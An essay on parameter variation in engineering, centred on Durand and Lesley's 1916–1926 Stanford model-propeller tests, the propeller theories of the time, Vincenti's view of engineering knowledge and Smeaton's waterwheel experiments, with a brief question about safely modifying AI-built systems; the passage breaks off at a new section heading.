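# Parameter variation: engineering knowledge without an underlying theory

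## Choosing a propeller before theory could predict its performance

Parameter variation is a method of engineering research in which engineers measure a device's performance repeatedly while systematically changing the quantities that define it or the conditions it works under. The measurements let a designer choose well even when no theory can predict them. Engineers use the method on many kinds of device, but historians and philosophers know it mainly through the tests of model aircraft propellers that William F. Durand and E. P. Lesley ran at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, published a study of those tests in 1979. Durand and Lesley spent ten years measuring wooden models because propeller designers of about 1915 could calculate only part of what they needed to know.

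### The designer's problem

The designer typically had an engine, an airframe and a target speed, and needed a propeller to suit all three. A propeller is a set of twisted blades on a hub, each shaped in cross-section like a wing. The engine turns the propeller, the blades drive air backwards, and the reaction, called thrust, pushes the aircraft forwards. The twisting effort that the engine has to supply is called torque.

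Henry Watts ran the technical work on propellers for the British Admiralty and then the Air Ministry during the First World War. Watts (1920), in *The Design of Screw Propellers*, explained why it was hard to choose a propeller. A petrol engine works best at one speed of rotation. The propeller's resistance to turning increases as it spins faster, so the engine and propeller settle at the speed where their torques balance. The engine runs too slowly if the resistance is too high and races if it is too low. The resistance also depends on how fast the aircraft is flying, which the designer could only estimate until the aircraft had flown with some propeller. Designers therefore often made a trial propeller for a guessed speed and corrected it after the first flights.

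Each pairing of engine and aircraft therefore needs its own propeller. Shipbuilders had a similar problem, and they made small changes to propellers that had already worked. By 1920, aircraft engines ranged from 30 to 800 horsepower and from 500 to 2,200 revolutions per minute, and aircraft flew at 40 to 160 miles per hour. Watts thought these ranges were too wide for the shipbuilders' method.

A designer choosing a propeller has to set its diameter and pitch, and the width, outline and cross-sectional shape of its blades. The diameter, D, is the width of the circle that the blade tips sweep. The pitch is the distance the propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through the air as a screw moves through wood, and the pitch ratio is the pitch divided by the diameter. All the possible combinations of these choices make up the design space.

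A propeller's efficiency is its useful power (thrust multiplied by airspeed) divided by the power the engine delivers to it. Watts put ordinary values at around 75 per cent, with 85 per cent in special cases.

Air gives way, so a working propeller advances less than its pitch with each turn, and the shortfall, as a fraction of the pitch, is the slip. How far it does advance is the subject of the most useful number in the field, the advance ratio:

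J = V/(nD)

Here V is the airspeed and n is the number of revolutions per second. V/n is the distance covered in one turn, so J is that distance measured in diameters, and it has no units. It equals the pitch ratio multiplied by one minus the slip. J fixes the direction from which the air meets each part of the blade, so two propellers of the same shape running at the same J meet the air at the same angles, whatever their size. A single curve of efficiency against J can then describe all propellers of that shape.

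Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* works through the example of an 8-foot propeller turning at 1,200 revolutions per minute on an aircraft flying at 72 miles per hour, 3,000 feet up. The airspeed is 105.6 feet per second and the propeller makes 20 turns a second, so J is 105.6/(20 × 8), or 0.66. Durand then read the thrust and torque off curves he had measured on a 3-foot model of the same shape. They gave 347 pounds of thrust for 89.5 horsepower, an efficiency of 0.742. The pitch ratio is 0.9, so the pitch is 7.2 feet, but the propeller advances only 5.28 feet per turn, a slip of about 27 per cent.

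The calculation takes a few lines once somebody has the curves. Without them, a designer in 1915 had two theories to try.

### Momentum theory

W. J. M. Rankine put forward the older theory in 1865 for ships' propellers. It leaves out the blades and treats the propeller as a thin disc that speeds up the air passing through it. Air arrives at the aircraft's speed V and leaves faster in the stream behind the propeller, called the slipstream. The central result is that half of the gain in speed happens before the air reaches the disc. In the notation of the University of Cambridge's *Analysis of Propellers*, the air passes the disc at V(1 + a) and reaches V(1 + 2a) in the slipstream, where a increases with the thrust.

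The useful power is thrust times V, but the disc pushes on air that is already moving at V(1 + a), so it has to supply thrust times V(1 + a). Efficiency can therefore be at most 1/(1 + a). A propeller is more efficient when it gives a large mass of air a small increase in speed than when it gives a small mass a large one, which favors a large diameter.

For Durand's 8-foot propeller, the theory gives a value for a of roughly 0.125 and hence a maximum efficiency of about 0.89. The measured efficiency was 0.742. Momentum theory does not account for the difference of about 15 percentage points, which is lost to such things as blade drag and the rotation of the slipstream. It would also give the same 0.89 for every 8-foot propeller producing that thrust at that speed and height, whether the blades were broad or narrow, curved or straight, so a designer could not use it to choose any part of the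 propeller's shape except the diameter.

### Blade-element theory

In 1878 William Froude proposed a different approach, blade-element theory, which divides the blade into short strips and treats each one as a small wing. Designers came to know it by the name of Stefan Drzewiecki, who worked it out independently and made it practical.

A strip at distance r from the centre moves forwards at V and sideways at 2πrn, so it follows a corkscrew path. The path makes an angle φ with the plane in which the propeller spins, where tan φ = V/(2πrn). Subtracting φ from the angle at which the blade is set there gives the strip's angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air. Wind-tunnel tests on a wing of the same cross-section supply the lift L and drag R at that angle. The strip contributes L cos φ − R sin φ to the thrust. The force against its rotation is L sin φ + R cos φ, and multiplying this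 by r gives the torque. Adding up the strips gives the thrust, torque and efficiency of the whole propeller.

This theory does take the shape of the blade into account, but the simple calculation uses the airspeed far ahead of the propeller, and momentum theory shows that the air speeds up before it reaches the blades. In a sample calculation by Durand and Lesley, one strip lies 13 inches from the centre of a 3-foot propeller running at J = 0.5. The blade there is set at 21.7 degrees and the path angle is 12.4 degrees, so the angle of attack is about 9 degrees. If the air at the disc moves 10 per cent faster than the calculation assumes, the path angle rises to 13.6 degrees and the strip loses about an eighth of its angle of attack, which reduces its lift.

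The wing data had problems too. Air spills around the free ends of a wing in a tunnel, and the effect depends on the aspect ratio, the wing's length divided by its width. A strip in the middle of a propeller blade may not behave like a complete model wing. The speed of the test also affects the results, and each blade disturbs the air for the next. In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, Durand and Lesley reviewed the corrections for these effects and found no generally accepted theory for calculating their size.

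They therefore tried the theory with no corrections, which is close to what a designer of 1915 would have had, and compared its predictions with their measurements on 80 model propellers. They made wings to match 48 blade sections, had them tested at the California Institute of Technology, and computed the performance of every propeller from the results. Over the normal working range, the computed power differed from the measured power by 7.6 per cent on average, and the computed efficiency was off by 3.2 percentage points. Of 300 computed values of power, 153 were too low and 147 too high. Individual errors could be considerably larger than the average. For the shape in Durand's worked example, at J = 0.5, the computed power was about 13 per cent too low.

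Durand and Lesley had hoped that the errors would be regular enough for a simple correction factor. They judged the errors too large and erratic for that, and accepted the uncorrected theory only for approximate estimates and comparisons. Some of the error came from the wing tests. When a second laboratory tested some of the same sections at the same 30 miles per hour, the power computed from its data differed from the first laboratory's by about 7.5 per cent, as much as the theory's average error.

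Other engineers had a higher opinion of the theory. Blake Corson, of the Langley Aeronautical Laboratory, called the early theories' agreement with experience "remarkably good" given their simple assumptions, and thought their relative success partly explained why nobody made a major advance between 1878 and about 1915. Watts, drawing on experience with a great many wartime propellers, considered the simple theory sufficient for routine design.

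These judgements conflict less than they seem to. A designer could use blade-element theory to get an engine running near its proper speed. The power a propeller absorbs rises roughly as the cube of its speed of rotation, so an error of 7.6 per cent in power changes the speed at which engine and propeller balance by only two or three per cent, and an experienced designer could allow for some of that. The theory was less useful for choosing between similar blades, because a method that is typically wrong by three points of efficiency cannot reliably rank two blades that differ by two. It also tended to underrate narrow blades and overrate wide ones, and blade width was one of the things a designer had to choose. For a more correct estimate of efficiency, Watts referred readers to his later chapters, where he dealt with interference between the blades.

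*The General Theory of Blade Screws*, a report of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American government's aeronautical research body, promised "an exact quantitative analysis" of the whole working of the propeller. But Durand and Lesley's later comparison, also published by NACA, found that no accepted theory covered the corrections, so designers still could not rely on theory for them.

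"Before theory" here means before any theory was accurate enough for choosing the shape of a blade. Designers already had less accurate theories and used them.

### Vincenti and the "applied science" view

Vincenti was unusually qualified to study this episode. He joined NACA's new Ames laboratory in California in June 1940 as its fourth engineer, where he helped design the agency's first sizable supersonic wind tunnel and then ran it. He became a professor at Stanford in 1957. In Invention & Technology's *What Engineers Know*, an interview from 1997, he recalled looking for something historical to write about "with a minimum of additional work". Durand and Lesley had run their tests at Stanford. As he studied the tests, he began to wonder what the two men had been doing besides testing propellers, and what sort of knowledge they had produced.

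Vincenti's article on the propeller tests appeared in *Technology and Culture* in 1979 with the subtitle "A Case Study in Technological Methodology". The tests became one of five case studies in his 1990 book, *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. In the memorial *Walter G. Vincenti*, his Stanford colleague Corn (2026) writes that Vincenti, who had spent years producing knowledge about high-speed airflow, did this work because he rejected the cliché that engineers merely apply science.

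The blog post *Engineering Knowledge* (2014) rejects the cliché that engineering is "applied science", in which scientists find things out and engineers use the findings to make objects, by a process of no great intellectual interest. If that were right, a philosopher who understood scientific knowledge would already understand engineering knowledge. Vincenti also objected to this view, and *The Nature of Technological Knowledge* records that several philosophers have argued that "applied science" is an inadequate description of technology.

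Vincenti's objection was largely historical. He told Invention & Technology that it is hard to find cases where the theory was well worked out before the practice. Thermodynamics, his example, began as an attempt to explain steam engines that people had already built. His earlier book with the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg gave another example, the Britannia Bridge in Wales. In the 1840s its engineers wanted to run trains through wrought-iron tubes with unsupported spans of 450 feet. Tests showed that the thin plates along the top would buckle, a problem nobody had studied, and the engineers learned to deal with it through further tests. Hardly anyone built another bridge of this type, but the knowledge spread to cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aircraft. Vincenti's point was that engineers had learned and passed on something that no earlier theory had supplied.

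Vincenti thought engineers needed theory. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) described how research engineers used experiments to find out how well a theory would serve a designer. Durand and Lesley's comparison was a test of this kind. A theory with sound principles can fail such a test because nobody can supply the numbers needed to apply it.

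A defender of the applied-science view could still reply that the curves Durand measured may have been a stopgap, useful until theory could predict propeller performance, and that the person using them may have had answers without understanding anything. Whether that is right depends on what a user can learn from a body of measured results beyond the results themselves.

The same issue now arises with AI-built systems, meaning devices, programs or AI models designed largely by an automated search or an AI system. Their owners may have extensive measurements of how a design performs but no theory of why it performs that way. Eventually someone will want to change one of these systems, and will want good reason to believe beforehand that the change will keep it within its safety limits. What do engineers know when they have measured results but no theory that could have predicted them? Is that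 knowledge enough to change an AI-built system safely?

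## The Stanford propeller tests, 1916–1926

Durand and Lesley built a wind tunnel at Stanford in the autumn and winter of 1916–17, mainly to test propellers. Durand wanted to give designers coefficients from models spread fairly evenly over the field of propeller design, and to collect model results to compare with later flight tests of full-size propellers. The first series, which he published as NACA Report 14, covered 48 models.

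### The tunnel and the instruments

They chose a type of tunnel named after the French engineer Gustave Eiffel, in which the test takes place in a nearly airtight room. An 11-foot fan sucked air out of the room through a long, widening duct. This lowered the pressure in the room, so outside air rushed in through a funnel on the opposite side and crossed the room as an open stream 5.5 feet in diameter. The ducts were cotton sheeting stretched over wooden battens and painted with the dope that aircraft builders used on wings. A honeycomb of soldered roofing tin straightened the incoming air. The wind speed varied by only about 1.25 per cent across the stream.

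Each model was 3 feet in diameter. A stream too narrow for its propeller would distort the readings, so Durand blocked off the outer part of the honeycomb in steps and measured the same model each time. Thrust and torque hardly changed when he narrowed the stream from its full 5.5 feet to 5, so the full stream was evidently wide enough. They rose by 2 to 3 per cent at 4.5 feet and by 6 to 7 per cent at 4 feet.

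To measure thrust, Durand and Lesley mounted the model propeller on a shaft that could slide lengthwise. A motor outside the wind turned the shaft through gears that left it free to slide, so only a lever resisted the propeller's pull. The lever was connected to a scale beam, where the operator balanced the pull with weights, to about a hundredth of a pound.

Torque was harder to measure. They cut the motor's shaft and joined the ends with a coiled spring, which twisted as the propeller resisted turning. A disc on each side of the spring carried a metal contact. With no load, both contacts passed their brushes at the same instant and completed a circuit, and the operator heard a click in a telephone receiver. Under load, the twist in the spring put the contacts out of step and the clicking stopped. The operator then moved one brush round until the clicking returned, and the angle the brush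 had moved gave the torque.

To measure the shaft's speed, the experimenters geared it to a drum that moved a strip of paper past a pencil, one inch for every 50 revolutions, while a pendulum jogged the pencil once a second. They determined the wind speed from the difference in pressure between the sealed room and the building around it. Every day they calibrated that difference against a Pitot tube, a standard instrument that measures airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air.

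During a run the fan kept the wind at about 30 or 40 miles per hour, or about 20 for a few extreme cases, and the operator spun the model faster in steps. Spinning a propeller faster in the same wind lowers J, so one run started where the propeller barely pulled and worked down through the values of J that an aircraft would meet in service. Each set of readings gave two coefficients:

T_c = T/(ρV²D²) and Q_c = Q/(ρV²D³)

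Here T is the thrust, Q the torque and ρ the density of the air. The useful power is TV and the shaft delivers 2πnQ, so the efficiency is (T_c/Q_c) × J/2π. To check that curves plotted against J hold for any size, Durand tested copies of one 36-inch model at 30, 42 and 48 inches. At the same J, all four sizes gave nearly the same coefficients. The original's differed slightly from those of the three copies, which he attributed to a small difference in shape.

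### Forty-eight shapes

Durand varied five features of the blade and kept the diameter at 36 inches.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Pitch ratio | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Pitch along the blade | uniform, variable |
| Mean blade width, as a fraction of the radius | 0.15, 0.20 |
| Outline | nearly straight and parallel, curved and tapering |
| Driving face (the rear surface, which pushes the air) | flat, hollowed |

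One feature has three values and the other four have two each, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 48, combinations. Durand's list of models includes each one once. Nos. 1 to 12 have flat faces and uniform pitch, and Nos. 13 to 24 have flat faces and variable pitch. Nos. 25 to 36 and 37 to 48 repeat those two sets with hollowed faces. Each set of twelve covers every combination of the three pitch ratios, two widths and two outlines.

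A complete grid like this takes a lot of carving, but it lets the experimenter repeat each comparison many times. The 48 models form 24 pairs of one flat-faced and one hollow-faced model that match in every other listed feature. They can be paired the same way for width, outline and pitch distribution. A carving error might explain why a wide blade beats a narrow one in a single pair, but it is hard to believe that such errors would produce the same result in all 24. The grid can also reveal an interaction, where the effect of changing one feature depends on the value of another.

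The tests had gaps, though. They used only two values for four of the five features, which was enough to find the better of the two but not to find out whether a value in between would be better still. Durand set blade thickness by average practice and did not vary it, and all the models had two blades.

The carvers worked in sugar pine, a light wood that holds its shape once dry. They cut each blade to templates at six distances from the hub, then gave it two coats of shellac and two of varnish.

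### A drifting zero, and more models

The measured torque also included bearing friction, which the operator had to subtract. In 1917 the team measured this friction before and after each test, with a plain hub in place of the propeller, and assumed that it stayed constant in between. Lesley ran the 1918 tests while Durand was in Europe and found that the friction drifted slightly with time, as Durand and Lesley (1919) reported in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II*. He changed the procedure and retested all 51 models, the original 48 and the three copies.

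The errors were small. For model No. 1 at J = 0.79, correcting the torque from 4.38 to 4.27 foot-pounds raised the efficiency from 0.765 to 0.785. In some cases, mainly at high pitch ratios, the best efficiencies in Report 14 were off by 1 to 3 per cent. But the corrections reversed Durand's conclusion that blades of uniform pitch were generally a little more efficient than blades of variable pitch. On the corrected figures, the variable-pitch blades were generally more efficient. The other comparisons of efficiency in Report 14 did not change.

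Lesley also added 16 models. They introduced a pitch ratio of 1.1, a driving face half as hollow as the earlier ones, and six new outlines, some with the blade swept forwards or backwards. Another model had blades that the operator could unclamp and set to any angle. With three left-handed models, he could run two propellers one behind the other, turning in opposite directions. Each lowered the other's efficiency when both were pulling. He ran 67 of the models in still air to find out how hard they would pull on a stationary aircraft.

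That brought the number of models to 71. NACA's Report 141, the fifth in the series, gave the results and detailed dimensions for 80 models. *Experimental research on air propellers, 5* (Durand and Lesley, 1925) is a 74-page reprint of that report with changes. *Tests on 13 Navy type model propellers* (Durand, 1926) covers a smaller, later batch.

### Efficiency, J and pitch

Such tests produce a performance map, which is the measured performance for each combination of settings tested. The table below shows a small part of the Stanford map, taken from Lesley's corrected table. The three models all have narrow, tapering blades with flat faces and uniform pitch, and differ only in pitch ratio. A dash means that Lesley's table gives no value.

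| J | Pitch ratio 0.5 (No. 11) | Pitch ratio 0.7 (No. 7) | Pitch ratio 0.9 (No. 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.722 | 0.675 |
| 0.60 | 0.644 | 0.770 | 0.736 |
| 0.65 | 0.560 | 0.777 | 0.760 |
| 0.70 | – | 0.768 | 0.780 |
| 0.75 | – | 0.740 | 0.796 |
| 0.85 | – | 0.605 | 0.810 |
| 0.95 | – | – | 0.786 |

Every propeller's efficiency rises with J to a peak and then falls. When the aircraft is stationary, J is zero and so is the efficiency, because thrust does no useful work unless the aircraft moves. As the aircraft speeds up, more of the engine's power goes into moving it. But the blades also meet the air at a smaller angle, so the thrust decreases while the drag on the blades remains. Eventually the thrust falls to zero, and so does the efficiency.

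Efficiency drops faster above the best value of J than below it. No. 7 is most efficient at J = 0.65, and it loses about 9 points of efficiency when J is 0.2 lower but about 17 when J is 0.2 higher. A designer unsure of the aircraft's speed would therefore do better to choose slightly too much pitch than slightly too little.

Raising the pitch ratio increases peak efficiency and moves the peak to a higher J. Propeller No. 11, with a pitch ratio of 0.5, peaks at 0.707 at J = 0.50, while No. 3, with a pitch ratio of 0.9, peaks at 0.810 at J = 0.85. At low J the lower pitch ratio is more efficient. At J = 0.40, No. 11 reaches 0.680 and No. 3 only 0.595. So no single pitch ratio is best for all aircraft.

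No. 11 works best when J equals its pitch ratio, where its slip is zero by the usual definition. It still pulls at zero slip because that definition takes the pitch from the flat driving face, while the back of the blade is curved. A section with a curved back produces lift even when its flat side lies along the path of the air. Several models with a pitch ratio of 0.7 kept pulling until J was well above 0.9.

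The models with a pitch ratio of 1.1 had even higher peak efficiencies. The adjustable propeller's peak efficiency stopped improving at an average pitch ratio of 1.04, which Lesley reached by turning the blades about 8 degrees from their carved pitch ratio of 0.7. This limit applies to blades turned up from a lower pitch, because turning a whole blade changes the pitch by different amounts along its length. At 8 degrees, the pitch was 34.1 inches towards the hub and 40.8 inches towards the tip. A blade carved for the higher pitch can be more efficient.

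### The other features of the blade

Hollowing the driving face had the clearest effect. At the same J, propellers with hollowed faces absorbed between 11 and 35 per cent more power than their flat-faced counterparts, and the difference was larger for narrow blades than for wide ones. They were also less efficient. Among uniform, narrow, tapering blades, hollowing the face lowered peak efficiency from 0.777 to 0.740 at a pitch ratio of 0.7, and from 0.810 to 0.771 at 0.9. Durand found no exception in the working range. The half-hollowed section of 1918 gave results in between, so Lesley concluded that any useful amount of hollow would have to be smaller still.

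The wide blades had a third more area than the narrow ones, but in the 1917 tests they produced very nearly the same thrust at a given J. The narrow blades were usually more efficient, by roughly two to four percentage points at the peak for the tapering, flat-faced models of uniform pitch. Durand listed five pairs in which the wide blade was slightly more efficient at low J. All five had hollowed faces and straight edges, a combination shared by only six pairs in the grid. The effect of width apparently depended on the face and the outline together, which an experimenter varying one feature at a time from a standard flat-faced blade would not have discovered.

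Tapering the outline raised the efficiency of a narrow, flat-faced blade of uniform pitch by between one and a half and two and a half points. The corresponding wide blades gained less, and one lost a little. Sweeping the blade forwards or backwards made almost no difference, except for about one point near the peak for one shape.

The copies of No. 7 provide a rough test of how far differences this small can be trusted. In Lesley's table, No. 7 has a peak of 0.777, while its 42-inch and 48-inch copies, with nominally the same shape, reach only about 0.75. Durand thought small flaws in carving caused this. If so, such flaws could produce a gap of two and a half points between propellers that should be alike. Blade bending could also widen the gap. Lesley observed that under full load in the still-air tests a blade might bend by 1.5 centimetres at the tip, enough to change the angle there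 by two degrees.

A difference of one or two points in a single pair therefore means little. The evidence against hollowed faces is much stronger, because the difference was larger and went the same way in pair after pair. The evidence on uniform versus variable pitch is weak enough that a designer could treat the two as equal. The general result reversed on retesting, and even in the corrected table, variable pitch is slightly better at a pitch ratio of 0.7 and slightly worse at 0.5 for narrow, tapering, flat-faced blades.

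### From the curves to a propeller

The curves are easy to use when the propeller is known, as in Durand's 8-foot example, but a designer has yet to choose its diameter and pitch. Diameter appears in J and both coefficients, so the designer has to guess a diameter, work out J, look up the torque, compare the power with the engine's, and guess again if they don't match.

Durand supplied a second set of charts to avoid the guessing, using a method of Eiffel's. They plot the power coefficient, P/(ρn³D⁵), against J, with logarithmic scales on both axes. P is the power the propeller absorbs. On such scales multiplication becomes addition:

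log J = log V − log n − log D

log(P/ρn³D⁵) = log P − log ρ − 3 log n − 5 log D

Doubling the diameter then shifts a point by the same distance in the same direction, wherever it lies on the chart. Doubling the speed of rotation also shifts every point equally, but in a different direction. A designer who knows the power, air density, airspeed and engine speed can mark a point and draw a line from it in the direction for diameter until it meets a propeller's curve. The line meets the curve at the right J, and its length gives the diameter. Durand described ten constructions of this kind, for different combinations of known and unknown quantities.

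Designers still found the Stanford data hard to use. Walter Diehl, who worked for the Navy Department, remarked that everyone who had tried knew the difficulties. His *Application of propeller test data to design and performance calculations* (Diehl, 1924), issued as NACA Report 186, proposed a solution. The usual plots were fine for one propeller but awkward for comparing a family in which only the pitch changed. Diehl picked six of Durand's models, Nos. 139, 11, 7, 3, 82 and 113, with pitch ratios of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. They all had narrow, tapering blades with flat driving faces, which he considered closest to conventional practice. He replotted their results as continuous families of curves, from which a designer could read the proper pitch and diameter for given conditions. Further plots gave an aircraft's performance at any altitude once the pitch ratio was known.

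As a remedy, Diehl discarded most of the test results, keeping one blade width, one outline and one face and letting only the pitch vary. This was reasonable because pitch mattered much more than the other three.

*Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* also condensed the data, by plotting the speed of the slipstream against the speed of the blade tips, both as multiples of the flight speed. Each propeller gives a straight line over the range that matters in flight. The slope of the line depends mainly on the effective width of the blade, and its position depends mainly on the effective pitch. Two numbers, one for slope and one for position, therefore summarize a propeller, and a designer can estimate both for a new propeller of similar type.

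### A worked choice

Suppose an aircraft is to fly at 44.7 metres per second (100 miles per hour), its engine turns the propeller at 25 revolutions per second, and there is room for a propeller 2.5 metres in diameter. J is then 44.7/(25 × 2.5), or about 0.72. Interpolating in the table above gives an efficiency of 0.785 for a pitch ratio of 0.9 and 0.760 for 0.7. A pitch ratio of 0.5 is unsuitable, because that model's efficiency has already fallen to 0.56 at J = 0.65, where its data in the table stop. At this diameter, the designer should choose 0.9.

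The propeller also has to absorb the engine's power at that speed. Model No. 1 has the same pitch ratio and width as No. 3, but straighter edges. Interpolating between No. 1's published torque coefficients at J = 0.66 and J = 0.79 suggests that a 2.5-metre copy would absorb about 150 kilowatts, or 200 horsepower, at sea level. A tapering blade would usually absorb a little less. In later flight tests, Durand and Lesley found that full-size propellers absorbed 6 to 10 per cent more power than they had expected from the model tests, so a careful designer would allow for the difference.

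If the engine gives only 150 horsepower, the diameter of a propeller with a pitch ratio of 0.9 has to shrink to about 2.4 metres. J rises to about 0.75, and the propeller's advantage over one of the same diameter with a pitch ratio of 0.7 grows from two and a half points to more than five.

The comparison changes if the designer has room for a larger propeller. At 2.75 metres, J falls to 0.65, exactly the value at which No. 7 reaches its peak efficiency of 0.777. That is less than one percentage point below the efficiency of the 2.5-metre propeller with a pitch ratio of 0.9, a smaller difference than that between No. 7 and its own copies. The larger diameter also helps a low-pitch propeller use the engine's full power, since at a given J the power absorbed rises with the fifth power of the diameter, so 10 per cent more diameter means about 60 per cent more power. However, the tips of a larger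 propeller move faster, and the model tests were too slow to show the losses that come with high tip speeds.

Take-off performance might decide the choice between No. 3 and No. 7. In the still-air tests, at equal tip speeds of about 94 metres per second, No. 7 gave about 12 per cent more thrust per unit of power than No. 3. A designer whose aircraft had to leave a short field could reasonably choose the 2.75-metre propeller with a pitch ratio of 0.7 and lose almost nothing at 100 miles per hour.

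## What parameter variation is, and what it is not

Vincenti defined parameter variation with the Stanford tests in mind. Hansen, in *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, quotes the definition from Vincenti's 1979 article. By that definition, an engineer measures how well a device, material or process performs, again and again, each time "systematically varying the parameters that define the object or its conditions of operation".

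### The parts of the definition

Some parameters define the object, such as a propeller's pitch ratio or blade outline, and the designer can choose them. Others describe the operating conditions, which for a propeller are mainly the airspeed and the speed of rotation. Durand varied both, running each of his 48 shapes over a range of J. Because he varied the shape and not just the conditions, designers could use his results to choose between propellers as well as to see how one behaves in service.

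Performance is how well the object does what its users need it to do. Durand measured thrust and torque at the shaft, but not how air pressure varied over the surface of a blade, which would have interested a researcher trying to explain why one blade performed better than another.

"Systematically" is the vaguest word in the definition. Hansen describes an engineer making slight changes one at a time in a planned order. Durand used a full grid of 48 models. Changing one feature at a time from a standard blade would have taken only seven, but the grid could also reveal interactions between features. Either way, the experimenter decides beforehand which quantities to change and which values to try, and keeps the other quantities fixed or records them. Anyone comparing two results can then tell how their settings differed.

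An engineer who plans the series in advance may also test settings that look hopeless. Fred Weick, who had learned the method from Durand and Lesley's work, later tested metal covers for aircraft engines at NACA, in a series that ran from no cover to a complete one. The complete cover had seemed certain to overheat the engine, but it worked best after some changes to its air passages.

### Vincenti's claims for the method

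Vincenti's main claim in "Data for Design" (1990), his chapter on the propeller tests, is that parameter variation lets engineers design without an adequate theory, because it supplies the numbers they would otherwise have to calculate. He thought scientists used the method too. A physicist who measures a metal's electrical resistance at a series of temperatures is doing much the same thing. In his view, engineers were distinctive in using it to get data for design. He also noted that engineers often combine the method with working scale models, which scientists seldom have reason to build.

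Because their purposes differ, the engineer can stop when the data are good enough to design with and, as Hansen puts it, save the causes for later. The physicist will usually also want to know why the resistance changes with temperature.

Joseph Pitt (2001), a philosopher at Virginia Tech, went further in a paper also titled *What Engineers Know*. He argued that scientists aim to explain things and engineers aim to make them, and that engineers collect their solutions in reference works that people in other fields can use. Pitt saw nothing wrong with relying on good reference works of this kind, though some people dismiss the practice as "cookbook engineering". He thought engineering knowledge more reliable than scientific knowledge, because a scientific claim may be rejected along with its theory, while a table of stresses remains usable anywhere if the user allows for the circumstances.

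That proviso matters a great deal because the user has to know which circumstances to allow for. Scientists also publish tables, such as those of melting points, that have outlasted several theories of matter, so the quality Pitt admired seems to come from careful measurement, whether by engineers or scientists.

### Four practices that resemble it

Designers who made a propeller for a guessed speed and corrected it after the first flights were using trial and error on a whole product. Hansen regards parameter variation as an orderly version of the same thing. In both cases the engineer has to try something to find out what will happen, but the two methods differ in what the engineer learns. If trial and error produces a second propeller that is better than the first but differs from it in diameter, pitch and blade width, the designer does not know which change helped or whether one of them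 did harm, so the next aircraft will need a new round of guesses.

Building one successful prototype provides even less information. It proves that at least one combination of parameter values works. An engineer may need that proof, for example to persuade a doubtful customer, but it doesn't show how neighbouring designs would perform, such as whether a slightly wider blade would have done better or failed.

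A hypothesis test is harder to separate from parameter variation because the two can look the same in the laboratory. Zwart (2022), in *Engineering Laboratory Experiments*, gives the example of the Ruhmkorff coil, which produces high-voltage sparks. Heinrich Hertz used one to show that electromagnetic waves exist, Guglielmo Marconi to develop wireless telegraphy, and later experimenters to ignite fuel in engines. The equipment was similar but the purposes differed, and Zwart concludes that an experiment's type depends on its purpose. He sorted the experiments in more than 200 student projects at Delft University of Technology into eight types, including testing a hypothesis and determining how variables are related. The projects all came from one mechanical engineering faculty, so the list may not be complete for other fields.

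A hypothesis test compares measurements with a prediction made in advance. Durand measured efficiency to give designers the values they needed, so no result could count against a hypothesis. The same measurements can later be used to test a theory, as Durand and Lesley did with blade-element theory once they had wing data for comparison. Vincenti did similar work between 1946 and 1948, directing supersonic wing tests that showed how far designers could rely on theory.

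Scale modelling often accompanies parameter variation, but engineers can do either without the other. A shipbuilder who tows a single model hull to predict the resistance of one ship is modelling without varying the design. Greek military engineers, as Hansen relates, varied parameters without modelling when they changed the dimensions of full-size catapults to find the most effective ones. The Stanford tests combined the two practices, and each had its own errors. Carving flaws made supposedly identical propellers differ, which affected comparisons between the models. The extra power that full-size propellers absorbed was an error in scaling from model to aircraft, which a designer could have corrected without changing the ranking of the blades.

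### Smeaton's waterwheels

The English engineer John Smeaton used the method more than 150 years before Durand. In 1759 he presented the Royal Society with his measurements of how much of the power of falling water a wheel could use. In an undershot wheel the stream strikes paddles at the bottom. In an overshot wheel the water pours into buckets near the top, and its weight turns the wheel.

Mill builders had poor advice on whether to choose an undershot or an overshot wheel. The French engineer Bernard Forest de Bélidor claimed that undershot wheels did six times as much work as overshot wheels with the same water. In England, John Desaguliers claimed that an overshot mill needed a tenth as much water as an undershot one. Antoine Parent calculated in 1704 that an undershot wheel could use at most 4/27 of the stream's power, or about 15 per cent.

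Smeaton built a model wheel about two feet across, with a tank above it and a cistern below. A hand pump returned the water to the tank and kept the level steady, and a sluice let the water out at the wheel. As the wheel turned, its axle wound in a cord that ran over a pulley and lifted a pan of weights. Smeaton counted the turns in a minute and then changed the weight. One of his undershot runs included these results:

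| Weight in the pan (pounds) | Turns per minute | Weight × turns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 180 |
| 6 | 36¼ | 217½ |
| 8 | 30 | 240 |
| 9 | 26½ | 238½ |
| 10 | 22 | 220 |
| 11 | 16½ | 181½ |
| 12 | stopped | – |

The last column shows roughly how fast the wheel was doing work, and it is highest at 8 pounds. At that weight the pan rose 135 inches a minute, and the full load, including the pan and an allowance for friction, was 9.375 pounds. Smeaton multiplied the speed by the full load to get what he called the effect, 1,266 inch-pounds a minute.

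He also needed the power of the water, so he had to find how fast it struck the wheel. He wound the cord the other way, so that the weights helped turn the wheel, and adjusted them until it turned at the same speed with the water running as without. At that speed the water neither pushed the paddles nor held them back, so it had to be moving as fast as they were. It was moving as fast as if it had fallen 15 inches, and 264.7 pounds of it arrived each minute. The power was therefore 3,970 inch-pounds a minute, and the ratio of effect to power was 0.32.

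Smeaton repeated the procedure for 27 combinations of water level and sluice opening. The ratio at the best load was usually around 0.3 and tended to be higher when there was more power, so he took one third as a fair figure for large undershot wheels, about twice what Parent had thought possible. For overshot wheels, measuring the power from the full height of the fall, he found ratios from 0.52 to 0.76, typically two thirds. An overshot wheel was therefore about twice as effective as an undershot one, which contradicted both Bélidor and Desaguliers. The ratio was highest when the wheel took up most of the fall, so a builder with enough height should make the wheel nearly as tall as the drop.

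Smeaton's experiments fit Vincenti's definition. He measured performance repeatedly while changing the type of wheel, the load, the water level and the flow, and a millwright could use the results without knowing why they came out as they did. He also treated scale modelling as separate from parameter variation. He had finished the experiments by 1753 but did not publish until he had tried his conclusions on real mills, and he warned that a model could mislead anyone who forgot how it differed from a large machine.

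### A bridge and a wing

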